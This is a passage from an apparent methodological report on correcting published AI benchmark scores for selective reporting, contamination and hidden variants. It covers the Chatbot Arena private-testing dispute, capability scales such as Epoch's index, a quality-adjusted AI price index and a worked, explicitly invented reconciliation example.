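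Developers often have several candidate versions of a model. They can test them all privately and release the one with the best score.

**Runs.** A developer can also test a single model several times and report only the best run.

**Models.** Omitting unreleased models makes the frontier look lower than it is, whereas the other omissions usually make scores look higher.

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the benchmark results for Llama 4, released in 2025, "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026). Each score could have been real even if no single model achieved them all.

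### The best of many tries

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants. Their scores differ only by luck, but the highest will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the developer publishes only that score, it is too high by that amount.

The variants usually answer the same questions, so some of their luck is shared and cannot separate them. If each score has a standard error σ and the errors have a correlation ρ, the expected excess is

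σ × √(1 − ρ) × m,

where m is the expected maximum of that many independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The table applies this to a score of 75% on GPQA-Diamond, which has a standard error of about 3.1 points.

| Equal variants tested | m | Excess if ρ = 0 | Excess if ρ = 0.46 | Excess if ρ = 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 points | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
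| 10 | 1.54 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 1.7 |

The two higher correlations come from *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026), which compared five variants of one small model on two benchmarks. The variants' average scores had a correlation of 0.46 when the paper treated individual questions as the source of chance, and 0.92 when it treated whole subjects within the larger benchmark as the source. So even someone with all the variants' answers could reasonably arrive at very different corrections.

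In practice, some variants really are better than others, so choosing the best one can bring a real improvement. Suppose ten variants differ in true ability with a standard deviation of 2 points, and luck adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. The best score will be about 4.4 points above the average, but only half of that is luck. An agency that subtracted all 4.4 points would also remove the developer's real gain from choosing a better variant.

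### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of private testing comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 243 models from 42 developers, covering about 2 million contests. It found 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks. Reka, a small startup, had one, and academic laboratories had none. The conference version adds that the developer with 27 variants made one model public, which ranked second. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operator later said that Meta should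 have made it clearer that its listed model was customised to appeal to human voters.

To measure the gain from private testing, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The paper also contains a simulation, but its result is reported inconsistently. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points from 20. The formula above implies a standard deviation between variants of about 65 points in the first case and 27 in the second. The result therefore depends heavily on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ.

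Singh and colleagues also complained that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the leaderboard's user data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. Such data can help a developer train for the leaderboard. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a small model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its score on MMLU did not improve. They also found that the operator had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it listed only 47 as retired. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

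LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any developer could test variants privately, under a policy it had published in March 2024. It estimated the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and said this gain would disappear as new votes arrived. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

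The operator's estimate of an 11-point gain from 50 variants is plausible for luck alone. It implies a standard error of about 5 points, and with that error 27 equally good variants would gain about 10 points. The identical copies were scored less precisely, with margins of about 21 points either way. If those are the usual 95% margins, 27 variants scored that imprecisely would gain about 21 points. Either gain is enough to pass several close competitors, but is far less than 100 points.

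The operator is also right that choosing a better variant is not an error. But a variant that Arena voters prefer may be no better at other tasks, so an agency should be careful about using its Arena score to measure general capability.

Private testing continues on a large scale. LMArena's *two year celebration* reported more than 300 pre-release tests alongside about 400 public models. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants, withdraw them and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had wanted the operator to publish every private score and limit the number of variants, perhaps to three at a time.

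The operator now keeps a public list of retired models. If a developer tested a model anonymously before releasing it, the operator labels its score "preliminary" until enough new votes have come in. This helps, but if the old votes still count, the new ones only dilute the luck in the original score. With 3,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones, about 60% of that luck would remain. Counting only the new votes would remove it, and nobody would need to know how many variants the developer tried.

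### A test of the benchmarks developers report

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested whether models do better on the benchmarks that developers care about. It classed a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight leading developers had reported a score on it. It used only benchmarks from 2024 or later to keep the difficulty similar, which left 9 optimized-for benchmarks and 10 others. It then estimated every model's capability separately from each group, using a shared benchmark to put the two estimates on one scale. It repeated this with different shared benchmarks.

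On average, models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the optimized-for group of benchmarks. That is about a fifth of a year's progress at the long-run rate of 0.55 units a year. The researchers then split the benchmarks at random many times to see how often chance alone produced a gap this large. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so the gap is not statistically significant.

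This is weak evidence either way. With so few benchmarks, the test could easily miss a real effect. Treating the average p-value as the result of a single two-sided test gives a rough 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.31 units. The upper end would be more than half a year of progress.

The classification is crude too. A benchmark was classed as optimized-for if even one of the eight developers had reported a score on it once. Some developers may also have trained for benchmarks whose scores they never published. Both errors would tend to hide a real gap. But the groups also cover different skills. The "other" group includes creative writing and a factory-building game, so models could be weaker there even if developers hadn't optimized for any benchmark.

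This test could miss selective reporting in particular, because many of the scores came from Epoch AI or other outside testers, who may have published results that the developers left out. That makes the data better for measuring capability but less useful for measuring what developers hide.

### Modelling which results get published

Economists have a similar problem with academic journals, which tend to publish striking results. In *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias* (2019), Isaiah Andrews and Maximilian Kasy estimate how a study's chance of publication depends on its result, then correct the published results for this bias. Their estimates come from either systematic replications or patterns across many studies of the same question.

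Suppose a developer publishes 90% of the results where its model beats a rival and 30% of those where it loses. Its report contains 18 wins and 3 losses.

| | Published | Chance of publication | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins, by 6 points on average | 18 | 90% | 20 |
| Losses, by 6 points on average | 3 | 30% | 10 |
| Average lead | 4.3 points | | 2.0 points |

The developer's model still leads, but by less than half as much. The correction assumes that the unpublished losses resemble the published ones, which would be false if the developer hid only its worst losses. The agency also needs to know the publication rates, which it could estimate by having an outside tester run the model on every benchmark in a fixed list and checking which results the developer had reported. If developers differ in what they publish, the agency needs separate rates for each, and most developers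 release too few models for a precise estimate.

### Bounding the missing results

An agency can calculate how much the missing scores could change a developer's average, instead of estimating the scores themselves. Suppose it knows that a developer ran 20 benchmarks and published scores for 12 of them, which average 80%.

| Assumption about the 8 missing scores | Possible average over all 20 |
|---|---|
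| None, except that they lie between 0% and 100% | 48% to 88% |
| Their average is no higher than the published average | 48% to 80% |
| Their average is also at least 50% | 68% to 80% |

With no assumptions, the lowest possible average is (12 × 80 + 8 × 0) / 20 = 48%, which is too low to be much use. The floor of 50% could come from independent tests of similar models. Each added assumption narrows the range but makes it easier to dispute. The agency also needs to know how many benchmarks the developer ran, which outsiders rarely know.

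To avoid this difficulty, Yang and Chen propose a bound on how many private variants a developer could have tried before its lead stopped being convincing. The top model on an older version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open models, led by 2.61 standard errors. A single variant no better than its rival would get such a lead by luck about 0.45% of the time. The chance that at least one of several such variants would do so is at most 0.45% times the number of variants. That chance stays below the usual 5% limit for up to 11 variants. For 27 variants, the number found for Meta on Chatbot Arena, it could be as high as 12%.

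The 11-variant limit holds however the variants are related, but the lead can withstand more variants if they are very similar. By Yang and Chen's more cautious calculation, it would withstand 27 if the correlation between every pair were at least 0.85. Nobody outside the company can check the correlations, so Yang and Chen publish a curve showing how many variants the lead can withstand at each level of correlation.

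They also found that, of 394 claims that one model beat the next one down on that leaderboard, 391 lacked statistical support even if the developer had tried only one variant. An agency should therefore check a lead against its ordinary margin of error first, since this will often make it unnecessary to account for hidden variants.

### Scaling up random audits

An agency with access to developers' records could estimate omissions much as BEA estimates unreported profit. It would draw a random sample of model releases, compare the published scores with a complete log of tests, and apply the average gap to the other releases. Suppose it audits 20 of 100 releases and finds that published averages exceed the full averages by a mean of 3 points, and that this gap has a standard deviation of 4 points across releases. It would then subtract 3 points from the average for all 100, with a margin of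 error of about 2 points.

The method assumes that the log is complete and the sample is random. Developers can defeat it by running tests outside the logged system, so the agency would want them to register each test before they know the result. The agency would also have to decide which tests count. Developers test unfinished models throughout training, and including all those scores would make every finished model's score look overstated. The agency might sensibly count only tests of versions that were candidates for release.

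A few developers produce most of the leading models, and they may differ greatly in how much they leave out. The agency should sample releases from every large developer, because a purely random sample could miss the developer that omits the most.

### Comparing scores with an outside measure

In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), the economist Luis Martínez used satellite images of lights at night to study whether governments exaggerate economic growth. Lights generally increase as an economy grows, and satellites measure them independently of government reports. Martínez found that the same increase in lights came with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, and estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%.

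In a made-up example, a 10% increase in lights goes with 3% reported growth in democracies and 4% in autocracies, so the autocracies' growth figures are a third too high. This assumes that the same true growth produces the same increase in lights under both kinds of government, once the researcher has allowed for other differences such as the mix of industries.

For AI, the outside measure could be a private benchmark like CAISI's PortBench. Suppose most developers' models gain 8 points on the private test for every 10 they gain on public benchmarks, but one developer's models gain only 4. Half of that developer's reported improvement would be suspect. The gap would reflect contamination as well as selective reporting, so an agency that had already corrected for contamination would need to use the corrected scores in this comparison to avoid subtracting the same error twice.

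A developer whose models specialise in one skill can appear to be exaggerating their results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that some Claude models did better on SWE-Bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test of recognising places from images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. If the image test were the outside measure, Anthropic's coding scores could seem overstated when its models were in fact better at coding. The outside measure therefore has to test the same skill, and using several measures is safer than using one. Developers must also be unable to train for it, which becomes harder to ensure once an official statistic depends on it.

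### When a low score suits the developer

These corrections mostly assume that developers want high scores. In tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, a low score may allow a developer to release its model with fewer safeguards. If the developer tries ten equivalent test setups and reports the lowest score, that score will on average be 1.54 standard deviations too low.

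A developer can use the same test in marketing and in safety reports but quote different results. Suppose it tests its model's hacking skills with three scaffolds and gets 30%, 45% and 60%. It would quote the 60% in an advertisement for security software, and might quote the 30% in a safety report. The agency should lower the advertised figure for buyers who will use the ordinary scaffold. When the figure is for a safety threshold, the agency wants to know what a capable attacker could achieve, so it should start from the 60% and rerun that test to check that the result was not luck.

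Some low scores arise because testers made little effort to elicit a model's best performance. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports on chemical and biological tests with a reporting checklist called STREAM. Many reports gave basic information about elicitation, but readers may need more detail to judge whether the scores came close to what the models could do. This does not show that developers understated the danger, and they may have security reasons to withhold some details, such as example questions.

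An audit of test logs would not show how much higher a model could have scored if the developer had made a better attempt. To estimate that gap, independent testers would have to try for a higher score themselves, using the same model and a stated budget. The paper also recommends that developers say in advance what kind of evidence would indicate a substantial increase in risk, which would make it harder to explain away a high score afterwards.

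### Studies of outdated models

Academic research can understate AI capability even when nobody withholds a result. By the time a study appears, developers have often released better models, and many researchers start with cheaper or older ones.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found 18,574 papers published since 2022 that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and other fields. It used Epoch AI's index to compare the strongest model in each paper with the strongest one available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points, about half the distance between GPT-4o and GPT-5, and it grew by about 4 points a year. About 9% of the 2025 papers still mainly used GPT-3.5 or an older model, although many of these identified the model only as "ChatGPT", so the researchers had to assume a version.

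The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers do not give the date of their tests. Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap was 14.8 points if they assumed no delay and 3.8 if they assumed a full year. It was 3.5 points in the 746 papers that stated a date and could be scored, but those papers may have been prepared more carefully than the rest. All of these estimates are above zero, so the direction of the error is much clearer than its size.

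The data do not show that pessimistic researchers are more likely to use old models. Papers with negative conclusions lagged 0.29 points less than those with positive ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. A larger problem may be that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the particular models tested.

An agency could rerun the most important of these studies on current models. For the rest, it should publish the model's name and the test date beside the result, and treat the score as a minimum for what the best current models can do, provided newer models have not become worse at that task. It could not correct the studies by adding 10 index points to each result, because a gap on a general index does not determine how much better a newer model would be at a specific task, such as diagnosing a rash.

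## Combining benchmarks into one scale over time

Once an agency has corrected its scores, it has a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and most of the cells are empty. Zhu's table, for example, has scores for less than 8% of the possible pairs. Averaging whatever scores a model happens to have gives absurd results, as in these examples from Epoch AI's 2025 data on three mathematics tests:

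| Model | GSM8K | Mock contest | FrontierMath | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 91% | – | – | 91% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | – | 47% |
| GPT-5 | – | 87% | 25% | 56% |

The average puts a small coding model from 2024 far above GPT-5. If the agency dropped GSM8K because it had become too easy, GPT-4's average would fall from 47% to 1%, although the model had not changed.

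GPT-4 took two of the tests, so its scores allow a comparison of the other two models. It matches the Qwen model on GSM8K but solves almost nothing in the mock contest, where GPT-5 gets 87%, so GPT-5 must be much more capable than the Qwen model. A capability scale extends this kind of inference to all models and benchmarks at once.

### The formula

The scale gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. A score s cannot simply be proportional to the gap between them, because it has to stay between 0% and 100%. But the logarithm of the odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), can take any value, so the formula makes that proportional to the gap:

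ln(s/(1 − s)) = a(C − D).

Solving for s gives the expected score:

s = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

This is CAISI's formula with one addition, the slope a. The slope is steep when a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them. It is shallow when the benchmark mixes easy and hard questions.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. For a model with a capability of 150, the calculation for ARC-AGI is

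0.21 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.966, and 1/(1 + e^(−0.966)) ≈ 0.72.

The expected score is 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. A model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 on WeirdML.

A benchmark's slope also determines how much a correction to its score changes the model's estimated capability. Suppose the model has only two scores, on ARC-AGI and WeirdML, both equally noisy, and 7 percentage points of one are due to contamination. Removing those points lowers the model's estimated capability by about 1.3 points if the contaminated benchmark is ARC-AGI, and by about 0.6 if it is WeirdML. ARC-AGI has the steeper slope, so it separates models better and has more weight in the estimate.

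The S-shaped curve is an assumption. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which fitted the scores about equally well. On the straight line, a five-point difference in score represents the same difference in capability near 100% as near 50%, while on the S-curve it represents a much larger one near 100%. The distances between models near the top of a benchmark are therefore uncertain.

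### Fixing the zero and the unit

Expected scores depend only on a(C − D), so they don't determine the scale's zero point or its unit. Adding 100 to every capability C and every difficulty D changes no expected score, and neither does doubling them all while halving every slope a. Whoever builds the scale therefore has to fix two values, as the Celsius scale does with the freezing and boiling points of water.

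*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fixed the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index instead fixes the scores of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places the others on the linear scale those two scores define. Epoch AI says it may revisit these reference points as it adds models and benchmarks.

Using models as reference points could distort an adjusted index. On the paper's original scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 1.81 and GPT-5 at about 2.65. The index sets these to 130 and 150, so a stronger model at 3.07 would get 160. Suppose a correction for contamination lowers GPT-5 to 2.55 and changes nothing else. If the agency sets GPT-5 to 150 again, the stronger model rises to 164, even though its score on the original scale has not changed. The agency should keep the old conversion and let GPT-5 drop to about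 148.

### Error ranges and what they leave out

Epoch AI used to look for the single set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the observed scores. In November 2026 it announced a Bayesian method, according to its staff page *Alexander Barry*. The new method produces thousands of sets of values, with more plausible sets appearing more often. A model's published value is its average over all the sets, and its 90% range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The probability that model A is more capable than model B is the share of sets in which A is ahead, so 3,600 out of 4,000 sets would give 90%.

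Each benchmark has its own level of random noise, which is largest for scores near 50%. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, the method assumes about 4 points at 95%. A model needs four scores between 10% and 90% to receive a value on the scale, because scores near the ends barely distinguish one model from another. The method uses no information about release dates, developers or computing budgets, so it does not assume that newer models are better.

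The error ranges account for random noise and missing scores, but not for errors that push many scores in the same direction. If all of a developer's scores are 5 points too high, adding more of them would only narrow the range around the wrong value. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no error range because the index measures every other model relative to them.

### A fixed basket of tests

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and their prices, takes a simpler approach. It runs a fixed basket of benchmarks on every model itself and publishes a weighted average of the scores as its Intelligence Index. This means that no scores are missing and one organisation controls the test conditions. The effect of a correction is also easy to calculate. If a basket has ten equally weighted benchmarks, removing 7 points of contamination from one score lowers the index by 0.7 points.

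But the basket goes out of date as models master its tests, and each replacement breaks the series. Suppose two models score 60 and 70 on the old basket and 30 and 45 on the new one, and a later model scores 60 on the new one. There are at least three ways to extend the old series:

| Method of joining the baskets | Later model's value on the old scale |
|---|---|
| Treat 15 new points as 10 old points, as for the first two models | 80 |
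| Add the later model's 15-point lead to the 70 | 85 |
| Raise the 70 by the same proportion as from 45 to 60 | 93 |

All three rank the models in the same order, but the latest improvement is 10, 15 or 23 points depending on which is used. A capability scale has the same problem, but it is harder to see because the formula determines how the tests are joined.

An agency could publish both kinds of index. A fixed basket is better for comparing current models, but only a capability scale can cover models that nobody can test any more.

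### More than one dimension

Because models have different strengths, a scale can also have several dimensions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cites Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, in which two dimensions explained most of the differences in scores. The first was close to general capability. Burnham called the second "Claudiness", a pattern common in Claude models of strong coding but weaker vision and mathematics.

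With two dimensions, the formula becomes ln(s/(1 − s)) = a₁C₁ + a₂C₂ − d, where d is still the benchmark's difficulty. Each model then has two capabilities to estimate, and each benchmark has two slopes. The data also can't determine the axes, because rotating them, which mixes the two capabilities in new proportions, leaves every expected score unchanged. The analyst therefore has to decide what each axis means, with little data to help because over 90% of the table is empty. Zhu tried to find out whether the benchmarks measure one dimension or several, but they overlapped too little to tell.

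Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a compromise that keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index but re-estimates each model's capability from the benchmarks in one domain, such as mathematics. A model with 160 for mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general value of 160. These values show what a model is relatively good at, but not whether models are improving faster at mathematics than at coding, because the method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace. To compare growth between skills, an agency would need separate scales and an independent reason to believe that their units were comparable.

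### The measured rate of progress

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applied the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The strongest models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or roughly 13 points on the index's scale.

The choice of benchmarks made little difference. When the researchers dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, the median rate was 0.54. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 had a larger effect, lowering the rate to 0.42. Neither check would reveal a fault that most of the benchmarks share, such as growing contamination.

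The result also depends on what counts as one benchmark. The method takes a single average score from each, so splitting a benchmark into two halves doubles its weight without adding any data. Suppose two equally informative benchmarks imply capabilities of 140 and 150 for a model. The combined estimate is about 145, but splitting the second benchmark raises it to about 147. Using results on individual questions would avoid this, but they are not available for many benchmarks. Until they are, an agency needs a written rule for when to count two tests as one benchmark.

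The researchers also tested whether the scale could reveal a sudden acceleration in progress. In simulated data with a moderate amount of noise, they detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months if all models sped up. But when the simulated pace never changed, they still found an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed.

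An alarm from this method is therefore weak evidence. Suppose the chance that progress has accelerated is 20% before any alarm, and the method detects 90% of real accelerations. An alarm would raise that chance to only 37%. In the real data, progress accelerated in April 2024 from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, just short of the doubling that the researchers required for an alarm.

### Same ranking, different growth

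In the made-up example below, developers release models A, B and C a year apart. Three scales rank them in the same order, with A fixed at 130 and C at 150.

| | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| Model B | 140 | 145 | 135 |
| Model C | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Growth in the first year | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Growth in the second year | 10 | 5 | 15 |

Progress is steady on the first scale, slows to a third of its earlier rate on the second, and speeds up to three times its earlier rate on the third. All three scales rank the models identically, so comparing the rankings would not reveal this difference. Growth rates depend on the spacing between models, which neither the ranking nor the two fixed values determine.

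People's impressions do not show whether the spacing between models is right either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1, yet many people found the later step less impressive. The paper suggests that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later step feel smaller, but also that its estimates for the oldest models are unreliable.

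Anchor benchmarks, which link old and new models, strongly affect the spacing. An error in an anchor can distort the estimates for models that never took it. Suppose an old test has a difficulty of 0, every slope is 1, and model X has a true capability of 1. X should score 73% on the old test, but contamination raises its score to 88%, which implies a capability of 2. X also scores 50% on a new test, so the new test gets a difficulty of 2 instead of the correct 1. Model Y has taken only the new test and scores 73% without contamination. Its estimated capability is therefore 3 instead of the true 2.

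### A price index built on a capability scale

Zhu investigated how much such errors could affect the measured price of AI at constant quality. The study covers text and code models that developers and hosting companies sell by the token, and its main period is January 2025 to July 2026.

The usual official method for software tracks each product's own price. AI prices fell by only about 7% a year (0.07 in logs) under this method, which misses most of the improvement because a new model usually enters the market at about the same price as the weaker models it replaces.

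Zhu therefore estimates how price depends on capability:

ln(price) = constant + β × capability + month effect.

The month effects track the price of a model of constant capability. Their change equals the change in the average log price minus β times the change in average capability. The average posted price rose slightly, by 0.07 a year in logs, but the models on sale became much more capable. The quality-adjusted price fell only because of this gain in capability, so the fall depends directly on the capability scale.

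That scale uses the same basic formula as Epoch AI's, but Zhu builds it in two stages. The first stage places the ten anchor benchmarks on the scale. The second holds them fixed while fitting everything else, which prevents new benchmarks with few scores from distorting comparisons between old and new models. However, any fault in the anchors affects everything fitted in the second stage.

Each model's capability is estimated with error, which Zhu handled in three ways. The simplest treats the estimates as exact. Regression calibration moves imprecise estimates towards the average of the models that entered the market in the same month. The third method draws 20 plausible values of each model's capability and combines the results. The table gives the yearly fall in logs, with 95% intervals.

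| Treatment of error | All ten anchors | Without six suspect anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates treated as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Plausible values | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |

Under regression calibration, the estimated fall is about 53% a year with the six anchors and about 30% a year without them. Yet the two versions of the scale rank 496 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.998.

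The explanation lies in β. Under regression calibration, average capability rose by about 1.5 standard deviations over the 18 months in both versions. With all ten anchors, one standard deviation of capability went with a difference of 0.82 in log price. Without the six, it went with 0.43. The yearly effect of rising capability is roughly

- 1.45 × 0.82 / 1.5 ≈ 0.79 with all ten anchors, and
- 1.53 × 0.43 / 1.5 ≈ 0.44 without the six.

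Subtracting the 0.07 rise in posted prices gives approximately the rates in the table. Dropping the anchors hardly changed how far the average model had advanced, but it changed the distances between individual models enough to halve the price difference associated with a given capability gap.

The correlation of 0.998 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 496 models range from very weak to very strong and any sensible scale would put most of them in roughly the right order. Zhu similarly argues that almost any competent measure would match the scale's correlation of 0.93 with Epoch AI's index.

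### How far to trust the price index

Before estimating anything, Zhu registered a plan that specified the plausible values. Zhu added regression calibration later, in a revision. Under the registered treatment, dropping the six anchors lowers the rate by 0.17, with an interval from −0.32 to 0.67, so the registered analysis does not establish that the anchors affect the rate. There is still good reason to look at the other treatments, because the plausible values ignore prices, which is known to bias β towards zero and could hide a real effect.

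The fall in prices was also uneven. In the registered version, half of it came in February and September 2025, mainly because of new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. An earlier version of the paper ran to August 2026 and gave a yearly fall of 0.73. Zhu dropped August after finding that its prices came from a different source. Among the 203 models priced in both July and August, the median price did not change.

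All these rates are far below the one Korinek and McKelvey found for the price per token, which fell by 97% a year, or about 3.5 in logs. They followed the cheapest model in each band of performance over an earlier period, while Zhu estimates the price of capability across the whole market. These differences may not fully explain the gap, because the prices of the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data fell by only 0.46 to 0.84 a year in logs, depending on how capable the models had to be.

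Zhu's index uses list prices, so it misses discounts, and it weights every listing equally regardless of use. It also measures price per token rather than per finished task. The paper's attempt to estimate price per task was inconclusive because every interval included zero. Its figures for how many tokens each model needs came from a single measurement by Artificial Analysis in summer 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months.

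### Testing the anchors

The registered audit examined four steps in the argument from benchmark scores to the price index.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Do the scores reflect the capability they are supposed to measure? | Failed |
| Does performance on these benchmarks extend beyond them? | Not established |
| Does the scale agree with outside measures? | Passed |
| Is the scale precise enough for a price index? | Passed |

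The strongest models have the most precise estimates, because developers and leaderboards test them on more benchmarks. Zhu had expected their estimates to be the least precise, because they come close to full marks on many tests.

The first step failed because of a test borrowed from school examinations. The test checks whether a benchmark is easier or harder for one group of models than for another of the same overall capability. If newer models do better on a benchmark than expected from their other scores, they may have seen its questions in training.

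The main registered version of the test compares models released before the benchmark with those released after it. This is suited to detecting contamination, which can affect only the later models. But seven of the ten anchors are so old that hardly any model in the data predates them. The second version compares models by year of release. It could test nine anchors and flagged the six that Zhu dropped: MMLU, WinoGrande, ARC (a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI), GPQA-Diamond, HellaSwag and GSM8K.

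The four remaining anchors are not clearly clean. The main test flagged WeirdML, the mock mathematics contest and METR's time horizons, the only three it could examine. Neither test flagged MATH Level 5, a set of hard school mathematics problems, but it was too old for the main test and passed the other narrowly, with a p-value of 0.059. The comparison is therefore between ten anchors and four that are suspect in different ways, so the lower price fall of 0.35 is not a corrected version of the 0.75 figure.

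### What else could explain the flags

Contamination could cause a flag, but so could other differences between models from different years. Many newer models reason at length before answering, which helps more on some benchmarks than on others. Developers may also have changed their test conditions, and most scores for five of the six flagged anchors come from developers. Such changes cannot explain the flag on GPQA-Diamond, which Epoch AI ran itself. Zhu's table of results gives p-values but no directions, so it doesn't show whether newer models scored too high, as we would expect from contamination.

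The fall in the estimated rate isn't evidence of contamination either. Zhu points out that the list of six came from the same audit, so dropping them can only measure how much the index depends on them. The index also depends heavily on them for a reason unrelated to contamination. Of the ten anchors' 783 scores from models released before July 2024, only 76 are on the four that remain, so dropping the six removes about 90% of the early evidence that connects old models to new ones. This loss alone could change the spacing.

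Dropping other sets of six anchors could separate the two effects. There are 210 possible sets. If dropping most of them moved the price index as much as dropping the suspect six did, the cause would probably be the thin link between old and new models. If dropping the suspect six moved the index unusually far, contamination or another fault specific to them would become more likely, especially if the comparison sets removed a similar number of early scores.

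An agency could also correct the anchors instead of dropping them, which would preserve the early scores. After correcting GSM8K with GSM1k, for example, it would refit the scale and compare the models' ranking and the gaps between them before and after. The gaps matter because a correction could halve the measured growth without changing the ranking.

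## Publishing the adjusted figure with its corrections, error and revisions

An agency that subtracts points from a developer's score has to let readers check the subtraction. BEA does this for profits with its yearly reconciliation table. A table for an AI score could follow the same layout, but it would need an extra column for each correction's margin of error, because the corrections are estimates.

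### A worked reconciliation

Larkfield, its model and all the numbers in this example are invented. Larkfield reported that its model scored 86% on a benchmark of 200 questions, and has since withdrawn the model. The agency wants to know what the model would have scored in one attempt, with the standard scaffold, on questions it had never seen. It can no longer run the model, so it estimates the corrections from other evidence:

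1. It reruns a sample of Larkfield's other models once each on the benchmark under standard conditions. They score 6 points lower on average than Larkfield reported.
2. It gives a matching test of new questions to similar models from developers that test only one version of each model. Contamination accounts for 5 points on average.
3. Larkfield's test logs show that it tries ten candidate versions of every model and reports the best. If the versions are equally good and their scores differ by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will on average be 1.54 × 2 ≈ 3 points too high.

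| Invented example | Corrections added separately | Each point counted once | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported score | 86 | 86 | ±5 |
| Test conditions | −6 | −6 | ±5 |
| Contamination | −5 | −5 | ±5 |
| Selection of the best version | −3 | −1 | ±2 |
| **Adjusted score** | **72** | **74** | **±9** |

### Points counted twice

The score of 72 is too low because the corrections for test conditions and selection overlap. Larkfield's winning versions led partly because of a lucky run, and a fresh run does not repeat that luck. The 6-point gap between reported scores and reruns therefore already includes some of the 3 points subtracted for selection.

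The size of the overlap depends on where the luck came from. Suppose luck in the run has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and luck in suiting these particular questions has a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Their combined standard deviation is √(1.6² + 1.2²) = 2 points. Each source contributes to the winner's luck in proportion to its variance, so luck in the run accounts for 1.6²/2² = 64% of the 3.1 points, or 2.0 points. The reruns remove those 2.0 points but leave the other 1.1, because they use the same questions, which still suit the winning versions.

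The selection correction could also overlap with the contamination correction. A version that happens to suit the old questions will do worse on new ones, just as a contaminated model does. If the agency had measured contamination by testing Larkfield's own models on new questions, that correction would already have removed the gain from selection, and the selection line should have been zero.

The order of the corrections also matters if the agency calculates in log-odds. Suppose it subtracts 0.40 for test conditions and 0.30 for contamination. An 86% score falls to 75% in either order, but contamination accounts for 5.1 points of the drop if subtracted second and 4.0 if subtracted first. The agency should fix the order in advance, so that nobody can make a correction look smaller by moving it up the table.

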